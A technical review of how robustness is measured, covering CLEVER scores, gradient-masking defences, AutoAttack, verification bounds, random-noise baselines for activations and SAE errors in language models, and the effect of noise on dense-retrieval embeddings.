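### The CLEVER score and Goodfellow's reply

In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to measure robustness without running an attack at all. Take the gap between the right score and that of one wrong label. If its slope never exceeds M anywhere in a region around the input, a perturbation within that region must be at least as long as the gap divided by M to close it. Taking the smallest value over all wrong labels gives

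ε ≥ min (gap / M).

This is a theorem, but it requires the steepest slope in the whole region, which nobody can compute by checking every point. The CLEVER score estimates M in three steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, compute the length of the gap's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit the 500 maxima with a probability distribution that has an upper end point, and use that end point as M.

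Extreme value theory justifies the choice of distribution, which fit well in nearly all the cases tested. But the method infers the steepest slope from 512,000 random points, and these can all miss a narrow steep region, just as a random-direction test can miss a narrow spike.

In the original results for the ImageNet network Inception-v3, 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target label, had a CLEVER score greater than the length of a perturbation that an attack had found. The score was not a true lower limit on ε for these images, because such a limit can never exceed that length. Weng and colleagues reply that the excess was small in these cases, which makes CLEVER a reasonable estimate but not a guarantee.

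Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected to CLEVER on the grounds that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters an ordinary, vulnerable network. The images look the same, and the network is as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust.

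CLEVER formally covers only functions whose slope has a limit, which excludes a staircase with sudden jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps so narrow that the samples miss them. This version is rather contrived. For a 784-pixel image, 512,000 gradients have about 400 million entries, so a typical run would miss every ramp only if the ramps filled less than roughly one part in 400 million of each stair. If a sample does land on a ramp, the enormous slope there makes the network look extremely fragile. The plain staircase is the more practical objection, since some published defences rounded their inputs.

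*On Extensions of CLEVER* responded to Goodfellow's criticism later in 2018. It computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the rounding layer, and notes that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids the saturation in the two-label example. The substitution works when the tester knows which layer to replace. Goodfellow had already acknowledged this, and his remaining objection was that CLEVER gives no warning when an unknown problem has hidden the gradient.

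### Defences that only hid their gradients

Gradient masking was also common in practice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven turned out to rely on unusable gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. (Some of the defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, which these figures leave out.)

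The attacks repaired the gradient in a way that matched the cause:

- If a layer had no useful derivative, such as one that rounds or denoises the image, they ran it normally in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For a denoiser whose output is close to its input, the approximation can be the identity function.
- If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws.
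- If gradients vanished or exploded in a long chain of computations, they rewrote the problem in new variables that avoided the chain.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search has failed because it had no usable gradient. One is that one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, or that attacks without gradient access succeed more often than those with it. Another is that the success rate stays below 100% even when the perturbation can be arbitrarily large, or doesn't rise as the limit on its size is raised. The last is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points finds errors where the gradient search found none.

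FGSM succeeded less often on two undefended ImageNet networks when the perturbation limit was larger, because it overshot. A tester checking how success changes with the limit should therefore use a search that can stop short of it.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide their gradients. A CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained this way had 47% accuracy under attack in 2018 and 44% when Croce and Hein retested it in 2020.

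### AutoAttack and the standard checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave researchers a checklist for evaluating defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists some of its main items as attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and evidence that each has converged. But Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and in 2020 they released AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It counts an image as fooled if any of four attacks succeeds:

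- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the loss that ignores rescaling, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, also aimed at nine labels;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

At 100 steps per run, this comes to as many as 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows the results for five CIFAR-10 networks, proposed by Madry et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. The values are the percentages of test images still classified correctly when the attack can change each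 pixel value by up to about 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, rescaling-proof loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
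| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On every network except Madry's, at least one attack performed far worse than the best one. On Xiao's network, FAB achieved nothing. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better there than all three attacks that use them, which is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. A tester who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have ranked Pang's network as the most robust of the five, although it had no robustness.

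Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It can still miss errors, particularly in a defence it was not designed for. For networks with random components, they had to average 20 gradients at each step and leave out FAB.

### What evaluations use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust networks, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it for the same reason. Smaller studies such as Durgule's still use PGD with 20 steps and a few restarts, so PGD's weaknesses with a fixed step size still apply to them.

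Researchers still find errors in evaluations. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent literature, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also describes flawed tests of purification, a defence in which a diffusion model cleans each image before it is classified. Testers computed faulty gradients through the random cleaning process and judged each image on a single run, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

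An attack that works on one defence often needs rewriting for the next, and researchers have begun to automate this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences, given their code. The agent that did best on teaching exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Newer models may well improve on these results from March 2025.

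There is no equally settled test for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on small perturbations of images, hindered by evaluations that lacked rigor, and that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate.

### Lower limits from verification

A lower limit on ε requires a proof that covers every perturbation within some distance, including those no search has tried.

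The simplest proof uses the inequality behind CLEVER with a value of M that is certain to be large enough. The product of the layers' spectral norms is such a value, because a network's slope cannot exceed the product of its layers' greatest slopes, and ReLU never makes a slope steeper. Szegedy and colleagues computed this product in 2013, but Weng and colleagues point out that the resulting bound is often very loose.

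The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound on the network's slope because it assumes that each layer's steepest direction feeds into the steepest direction of the next. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true slope is 1. The proven lower limit on ε is then 100 times too small, and with five such pairs of layers it is 10 billion times too small. Networks such as LipNeXt have a built-in limit on the steepness of each layer, which keeps the product small.

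Formal verification follows the actual computation more closely. Once a verifier fixes which ReLU neurons are active and which output zero, the network is linear and easy to check for errors. An exact verifier has to cover every combination of these states that can occur within the permitted distance. If 50 neurons could each be either active or inactive, there are up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, although good solvers rule out many of them at once. In 2018, Weng and colleagues considered exact methods practical only for very small networks.

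Faster verifiers instead calculate a range of possible values for each neuron and pass the ranges from layer to layer. These ranges include every value the neurons can take, but they can be too wide because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but calculating it from their separate ranges gives −1 to 1. If the final range includes a wrong answer, the error may be real or the range may just be too wide. Splitting the input region into smaller parts tightens the ranges but takes longer.

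At a given perturbation size, every image therefore belongs to one of three groups: those on which an attack has fooled the network, those a verifier has proved safe, and those on which neither has succeeded. The third group is the gap between the two methods, and it can be very small, as Croce and Hein found for a handwritten-digit network trained to make proofs possible. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the network classified 93.96% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved at least 93.32% safe. That left only 64 of the 10,000 images (0.64%) unresolved.

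That is a favourable case, because the images are simple and the training was designed to allow tight proofs. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that for large perturbations on CIFAR-10, networks with provable guarantees were not yet competitive with adversarially trained ones. Choosing a network that is easier to verify could therefore mean lower accuracy under attack.

For ordinary networks, CLEVER offers a rough idea of the gap in distance, provided one remembers that its lower figure is unproven. These are Weng and colleagues' averages for four networks without defences, using whichever of two attacks found the shorter perturbations:

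| Network | Attack, Euclidean length | CLEVER | Attack, maximum norm | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The attack's figure is 1.2 to 2.7 times the estimate under the Euclidean norm, and about 3 to 9 times the estimate under the maximum norm. Proven limits on the same networks could be much lower, because a proof has to cover slopes that were not found in 512,000 samples.

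## Choosing the random baseline inside language models

Most of the image experiments used isotropic noise. Inside a language model, isotropic noise is one of several reasonable baselines, and the choice of baseline can change a test's result.

A language model has a list of numbers for each token, called activations here, which every layer takes as input and adds to. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of the experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. A tester can add a perturbation to the activations at one layer and then run the remaining layers. Testers often measure the effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the perturbation.

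A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that reconstructs an activation by adding together a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes training as minimising the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction while keeping most dictionary entries at zero. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one concept the model uses. The reconstruction is never exact, and its difference from the original activation is called the SAE error.

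### The dispute over SAE errors

An SAE error is a perturbation with a length and a direction, so we can compare its effect with that of random noise of the same length. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee did this on GPT-2 small by replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

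One explanation is that SAEs systematically lose information that the model needs. The other is that isotropic noise is unusually harmless, which would make almost any other perturbation look harmful by comparison. Gurnee had already noted that real activations are not isotropic.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 across ordinary text. Isotropic noise has the same variance in both coordinates, so on average half of its squared length is in each. If the noise instead has the same variances as the activations, the first coordinate accounts for 100/(100 + 0.01), or 99.99%, of its squared length on average.

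The difference is much larger with more coordinates. Suppose 10 of an activation's 768 coordinates are active, varying like the first one, and the other 758 vary like the second. Isotropic noise has only 1.3% (10/768) of its squared length in the active coordinates, so it moves the activation along them by about 11% of the noise's length. Noise that matches the activations has 99% of its squared length there. If the later layers respond linearly, and only to the active coordinates, the matched noise changes the output almost nine times as much as isotropic noise of the same length.

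SAE errors also fall mostly on the active coordinates, because an SAE can reproduce an almost constant coordinate nearly perfectly by always outputting its average value. Comparing SAE errors with isotropic noise therefore compares perturbations in active directions with perturbations in mostly inactive ones.

The example assumes that the model is insensitive to directions in which its activations barely vary. This is plausible, because training puts little pressure on the model to respond to them, but its output could still change sharply along a direction in which real activations never move. Noise that matches the activations would hardly ever test such a direction.

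### Matching the noise to real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used more realistic noise. They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, where the covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Each perturbation moved a real activation towards one of these random ones. The model was much more sensitive to these directions than to isotropic ones.

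Later in 2024, Lee and Heimersheim tested SAE errors, which Heimersheim and Mendel had not done. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, they did so after finding a flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's baseline. The direction from an activation x to a random activation t is t − x, which partly subtracts the original activation. If x and t have the same length and are perpendicular, half of the squared length of t − x comes from subtracting x. An SAE error need not remove the original activation, so comparing SAE errors with this baseline would still be unfair.

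Lee and Heimersheim therefore perturbed each activation using the difference between two others. In one version they drew both from the normal distribution with matching mean and covariance, and in the other they took both from real text. Perturbations that included −x had a larger average effect than these.

The main experiments perturbed the activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token position. They used about 2 million tokens of web text, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence over all of them. Perturbation lengths ran from 0 to 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations at that layer. Repeating the baseline comparison with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

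Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's finding with isotropic noise. With matched noise, almost none of the excess remained at layer 6, where the SAE errors and the noise had "nearly the same" average KL divergence. At other layers, matched noise generally came closer to the SAE errors than isotropic noise did, but the remaining gap varied considerably. Lee and Heimersheim do not give an overall percentage for the gap or explain why it varied between layers. Engels and colleagues later said the effect had disappeared, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the other layers.

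The new baseline changes neither the SAEs' accuracy nor how much the model's predictions shift when a reconstruction replaces an activation. At layer 6, the result shows only that this shift is normal for a perturbation of that length in the directions in which activations vary.

SAE errors are systematic, as Gurnee suspected, even if on average they are no more damaging than random noise of the same length. Engels and colleagues used linear functions to predict the errors from the original activations in several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the SAE, these functions explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Independent random noise would not be predictable from the activations at all.

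The choice of baseline also affects whether SAE features appear to be unusually sensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim added single feature directions to activations in which those features were inactive. In every SAE they tested, the features had a larger average effect than isotropic noise. Matched noise was a harder test, and the features of some SAEs had a larger average effect than it while those of others had a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it uses at once.

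These results are averages, and Lee and Heimersheim caution that the pattern was less clear in individual cases. Isotropic noise is still suitable for some purposes. For example, storing every activation value with fewer digits to save memory causes rounding errors that are about equally large in all coordinates, and isotropic noise is a reasonable model of them. SAE errors follow the variation in the activations, so matched noise is the fairer comparison for them.

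### Flat regions around activations

The length of the perturbation matters as much as its distribution. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations in GPT-2 small while keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then rose. A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 68% of its own length, so the flat region is large. When they started from a random activation instead of a real one, the output began to change immediately.

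Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the sudden change happens. They moved activations near the start of the model in steps of 0.5, up to a total length of 50, and recorded the step at which the final activations changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 (a length of about 21) when moving towards other real activations, and step 52 (about 26) when moving towards random activations with matching mean and covariance.

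A test at a single length can therefore give almost any result. For the random targets, the position of the steepest point had a standard deviation of about 5. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, only about 1% of perturbations have reached their steepest point at a length of 15, but about 96% have at a length of 35. A tester who used only one of these lengths would conclude that the model is very robust or very sensitive, depending on which they chose.

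Changing the length of the perturbations can also change which one looks worse. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, either alone or along with the activations. When they lengthened these SAEs' errors, the effect stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, unlike the effect of matched noise. The errors would therefore look mild in a comparison at a length of 30 but not at 70. Testers should measure the effect over a range of lengths and report the whole curve.

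The gap between steps 41 and 52 is weaker evidence than it seems. Heimersheim and Mendel found a similar gap and took it as a sign that directions towards real activations are closer to the model's own features than random directions are. But both real and random directions include −x, and when Lee and Heimersheim removed that component, real and matched random directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result. The flat regions do not depend on this comparison.

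Other models have flat regions too. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The output stayed almost constant near each prompt and changed abruptly in between. In the smallest model, the output changed at a fairly steady rate for three pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust".

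Janiak and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights changed almost linearly. A random test on a small or partly trained model may therefore be a poor guide to a larger one. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, but *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

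Flat regions also limit what one can learn from slopes. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) calculated the Jacobians of individual layers along a path between two prompts in GPT-2 Large. The Jacobians were largest where the output changed suddenly, and much smaller near the prompts. Multiplying the slope at an activation by the length of a perturbation can therefore greatly underestimate its effect if the perturbation leaves the flat region.

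Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the flat regions to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The flat regions disappeared when they held the output of these blocks constant along the path. Doing the same to the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, made little difference. The regions also became flatter with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement, so they may not show up in a test that measures the effect only one or two layers later.

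Researchers disagree about why flat regions exist. In one theory, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with each other and later layers must suppress small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour this theory but acknowledge that the flatness could be a more general robustness learned in training. The disagreement makes little difference to the choice of test, since short random perturbations should do almost nothing under either explanation.

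Language models process even matched noise differently from real activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared real activations with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. The real activations usually grew moderately in length as they passed through the layers, while the random ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where this difference was clearest, a real activation grew more than a random one in 96.5% to 99.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. After several more layers, the random activations began to behave more like real ones, which suggests that the model gradually corrects them.

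Finlayson and colleagues also found a region of rapid change between most pairs of real activations, but not between pairs of matched random ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that random activations in GPT-2 have no flat regions of their own. Matching the mean and covariance may therefore be enough for choosing the direction of a perturbation, where Lee and Heimersheim found little difference from real activations, but the starting point should be an activation from real text.

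### Directions found by optimisation

A tester can also search for the directions that affect a model most. In 2024, Mack and Turner introduced a method called MELBO for finding steering vectors, which are vectors that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Earlier methods needed pairs of prompts that differ in a known way, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO needs no such pairs. It looks for a vector θ of length r at an early layer that maximises

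Σ ‖Z(θ) − Z(0)‖²,

where Z(θ) is the activation at a later layer with the vector added, Z(0) is the activation without it, and the sum runs over the tokens. The search works like projected gradient descent from a random start, except that it keeps the length fixed and has no right or wrong answer to aim at. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and the tester can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

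The length r must be intermediate, because short vectors do little and very long ones produce gibberish. At lengths where the optimised vectors gave fluent but clearly different text, random vectors usually caused only minor rewording or no change. Mack describes this as an impression from experiments, not a measured comparison. It is consistent with the flat regions, since adding a random vector of that length may leave the activation inside one, while adding an optimised vector moves it out.

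If r is very short, the best vector is the steepest direction of the Jacobian between the two layers. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, calculate this direction and several of the next steepest ones with a version of power iteration that updates many vectors at once. The method takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, a fraction of the compute MELBO needs, so examining every pair of layers in a model is practical. On Qwen3-14B, the vectors were nearly as effective as MELBO's.

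That result is somewhat surprising, because the Jacobian describes only the flat region around the activation, while MELBO measures the effect of a perturbation at its full length. The steepest directions inside the flat region must often be useful outside it too. Ayyub and Strand found a modest advantage for MELBO when the model generated whole answers, so the Jacobian may miss part of the effect.

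For short steps, the steepest direction's advantage over random vectors depends on the stable rank. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 activation values per token, so if the stable rank were 20, the steepest direction would change the later layer 16 times as much as a typical isotropic random direction. *JIVE* (2026) describes the same effect in image generators, where random perturbations generally failed to change the final image meaningfully because the singular values fell off quickly.

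Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test whether a model is more sensitive to two directions separately than to a mixture of them. For each pair of directions, they rotate activations towards each one, and towards mixtures of the two, until the effect reaches a set threshold. Comparing optimised directions with isotropic noise alone would repeat the problem in the SAE dispute, because an optimised direction might do better only by following the variation in the activations. Their experiment also includes a stricter control, built by averaging 30 differences between the activations of randomly paired texts.

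They summarise the result as an exponent p. If p is 2, a mixture needs the same length as either direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive each one is, and it needs more length if p is greater than 2. The last column below, calculated from the average exponents, gives the extra length an equal mixture needs. The contrastive directions come from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, and the principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

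| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | 95% interval | Extra length for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences of random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from all three baselines, including the strict one, so the variation in the activations does not explain their result. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps the baselines' intervals. All the differences are small. An exponent of 2.42 instead of 2 means that a mixture has to be only about 6% longer to have the same effect.

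Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponents are probably higher, because their directions only approximate the features the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from them. But when they searched a language model for directions with a high exponent, they tentatively found that many did not otherwise behave like features.

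As with a perturbed embedding, an activation moved by one of these vectors may not be one that any real text produces.

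## Retrieval models when the embedding is perturbed

The encoder of a dense retriever is a deep network with curved decision boundaries, but the comparison of embeddings that follows is simple enough to calculate exactly. For fixed document vectors, the boundary at which two documents swap places in the ranking is flat.

### When two documents swap places

Let q be the embedding of the query, and let a and b be the embeddings of two documents, with a ranked higher. If the score is the dot product, the gap between the documents is q · a − q · b, or q · (a − b). Adding a perturbation δ to the query changes the gap by δ · (a − b). The two documents tie when this change cancels the gap, and the shortest perturbation that achieves this points along b − a, from the higher-ranked document towards the lower one. Its length is

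ε = (q · a − q · b) / ‖a − b‖,

and anything slightly longer swaps them. If every document vector has length one, cosine similarity gives the same ranking and the same ε, because dividing by the query's length rescales all the scores equally.

Suppose the embeddings have k = 768 dimensions and length one, the cosine between the two documents is 0.8, and their scores differ by 0.02. The squared distance between the documents is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so they are 0.63 apart. The shortest perturbation of the query that makes the scores equal has length 0.02/0.63, or about 3% of the query's length.

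A random perturbation of length r typically moves the query by only r/√768, or r/27.7, along the line between the documents. This movement reaches 0.03 when r is about 0.88, which is almost the length of the query itself. Even then, the documents swap order in only 16% of draws, the chance that a normally distributed number is more than one standard deviation above its mean.

### Many rivals

In a real collection, the leading document has many rivals, and noise changes the ranking if any one of them overtakes it. Suppose a million documents all trail the leader by 0.02, each has a cosine of 0.8 with it, and the lines from the leader to its rivals point in practically independent directions. At least one rival will overtake the leader in half of all draws if each has about a 7 in 10 million chance of doing so. A normally distributed number exceeds its mean by more than 4.83 standard deviations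 about that often, so the required noise length falls from 0.88 to 0.88/4.83, or about 0.18.

| Independent rivals, all 0.02 behind | Noise length at which one overtakes in half of draws |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 0.18 |

With a single rival, the chance of a swap approaches one half only as the noise becomes extremely long, because half of all draws move the query in the wrong direction for a swap. One draw against a million independent rivals is about as likely to cause a swap as a million draws against one rival. The shortest deliberately chosen perturbation that causes a swap is still 0.03 long, so with a million rivals, random noise needs to be about six times as long as this worst case instead of 28 times.

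The required noise length falls slowly as rivals are added at the same gap. Enlarging the collection reduces it further because larger collections also contain smaller gaps. If 1,000 documents score within 0.02 of the tenth-placed one, their scores are on average 0.00002 apart. Noise of length 0.001 then has a more than 16% chance of moving the eleventh-placed document into the top ten. Keeping exactly the same ten documents is therefore hard in a large collection, although a swap between two almost equally good documents may not matter.

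Real rivals are rarely independent. If many documents report the same event, their vectors lie close together, so a perturbation that moves the query towards one usually moves it towards the others. In the example, the movements towards two rivals have a correlation of 2.5s − 1.5, where s is the cosine between those rivals, so they are independent only if s is 0.6. If the rivals are as similar to each other as they are to the leader (s = 0.8), the correlation is 0.5 and the required length rises from 0.18 to about 0.26. At s = 0.96, the required length is about 0.57. A million identical copies have the same effect as a single rival.

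Unlike an error in the query, separate random errors in the stored document vectors change the scores of even near-duplicate documents independently. An error of length r typically changes a score by r/27.7. If a million documents score 0.02 below the top one, at least one of them will outrank it about half the time when r is about 0.11. Independent errors throughout an index can therefore do more harm than an equally long error in the query.

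### Gaussian noise on embeddings

The most direct measurements come from research on privacy. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Vec2Text, to reconstruct a text from its embedding, then tested whether Gaussian noise could prevent this without harming search. They used GTR-base, a dense retriever with 768-dimensional embeddings, on 16 collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks. They cut every text to 32 tokens, which lowered the retrieval scores even without noise.

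The table gives averages over the collections. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the reconstructed wording matches the original. The noise lengths are √768 times the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation per coordinate | Noise length | nDCG@10 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
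| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.1 as a noise level that preserves retrieval, but the 10% drop in BLEU described there matches the row for 0.001.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embedding lowered retrieval scores by 2% on average. The largest drop was 6%, on the news collection Robust04, while the score on Quora, a collection of short questions, fell by only 0.5%. At a standard deviation of 0.1, retrieval failed completely.

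The many-rivals calculation explains the sudden collapse. If the vectors have length one and the noise affects both queries and documents, each document's score has one error from the document's own noise, with a standard deviation equal to the noise level, and another from the product of the two noise vectors, which grows with the square of the noise level. The query's noise adds a third error, but it shifts the scores of similar documents by similar amounts. The combined standard deviation of the first two errors is about 0.010 at a noise level of 0.01 and about 0.30 at 0.1.

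Suppose a relevant document scores 0.3 above 100,000 unrelated ones. The largest of 100,000 random errors is typically about 4.4 standard deviations, which is 0.05 at the lower noise level and 1.3 at the higher one. The relevant document therefore still ranks first by a clear margin at the lower level, but almost certainly does not at the higher one.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 queries from each of five BEIR collections and found the same overall pattern, but shows it only as a graph. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) tested the same noise levels against a different method of reconstructing text, but did not measure retrieval again. In this method, a language model proposes words, and a search keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the noisy embedding.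 For GTR, the overlap between the reconstructed and original words, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 52 at a noise level of 0.001, 54 at 0.01 and 32 at 0.1.

Noise of 0.01 made Vec2Text almost useless but did not affect the search. Vec2Text was trained on clean embeddings and could not handle noisy ones, even though they still contained the information about the text. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the embeddings of any two candidate texts, so it rarely changes which candidate is closer. Retrieval depends on the same kind of comparison, so it also worked with noise of that size.

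### Removing dimensions

Randomly deleting dimensions from every embedding is another perturbation that does not target a particular ranking. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. Deleting up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%.

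That is a good result for such a large perturbation. If the coordinates are similar in size, deleting half of them removes half of a vector's squared length. After rescaling to make up for the missing coordinates, the typical error in the score gap between the two documents in the 768-dimensional example is about 0.023. Errors of this size would reverse a gap of 0.02 about 19% of the time, slightly more often than query noise of length 0.88 would. The small losses therefore suggest that relevant documents usually lead by considerably more than 0.02, or that the documents overtaking them are often relevant too.

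Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) removed far more in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. The table shows their results for gte-Qwen2, a 7.6-billion-parameter encoder, averaged over six retrieval datasets and scored from 0 to 100. The last column is a rough estimate of the typical error in the gap between two documents with a cosine of 0.8, again assuming coordinates of similar size.

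| Dimensions kept at random | nDCG@10 | Estimated error in a score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 (all) | 69.2 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 68.3 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 67.4 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 61.8 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 55.0 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 0.16 |

The encoder lost less than two points when it kept only one-seventh of its dimensions. Classification was much less sensitive to losing dimensions, scoring 86.2 with 16 dimensions and 87.2 at full size. A classifier only has to separate texts into a few groups, while a retriever has to pick a few documents out of a whole collection.

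The retrieval losses could be larger in practice, because Tsukagoshi and Sasano used reduced collections to save computing time. For each query, these contain 250 difficult wrong documents selected by other retrieval methods. They therefore include many of the wrong documents that rank closest to the relevant ones, but may omit those that would outrank a relevant document after gte-Qwen2's dimensions are deleted.

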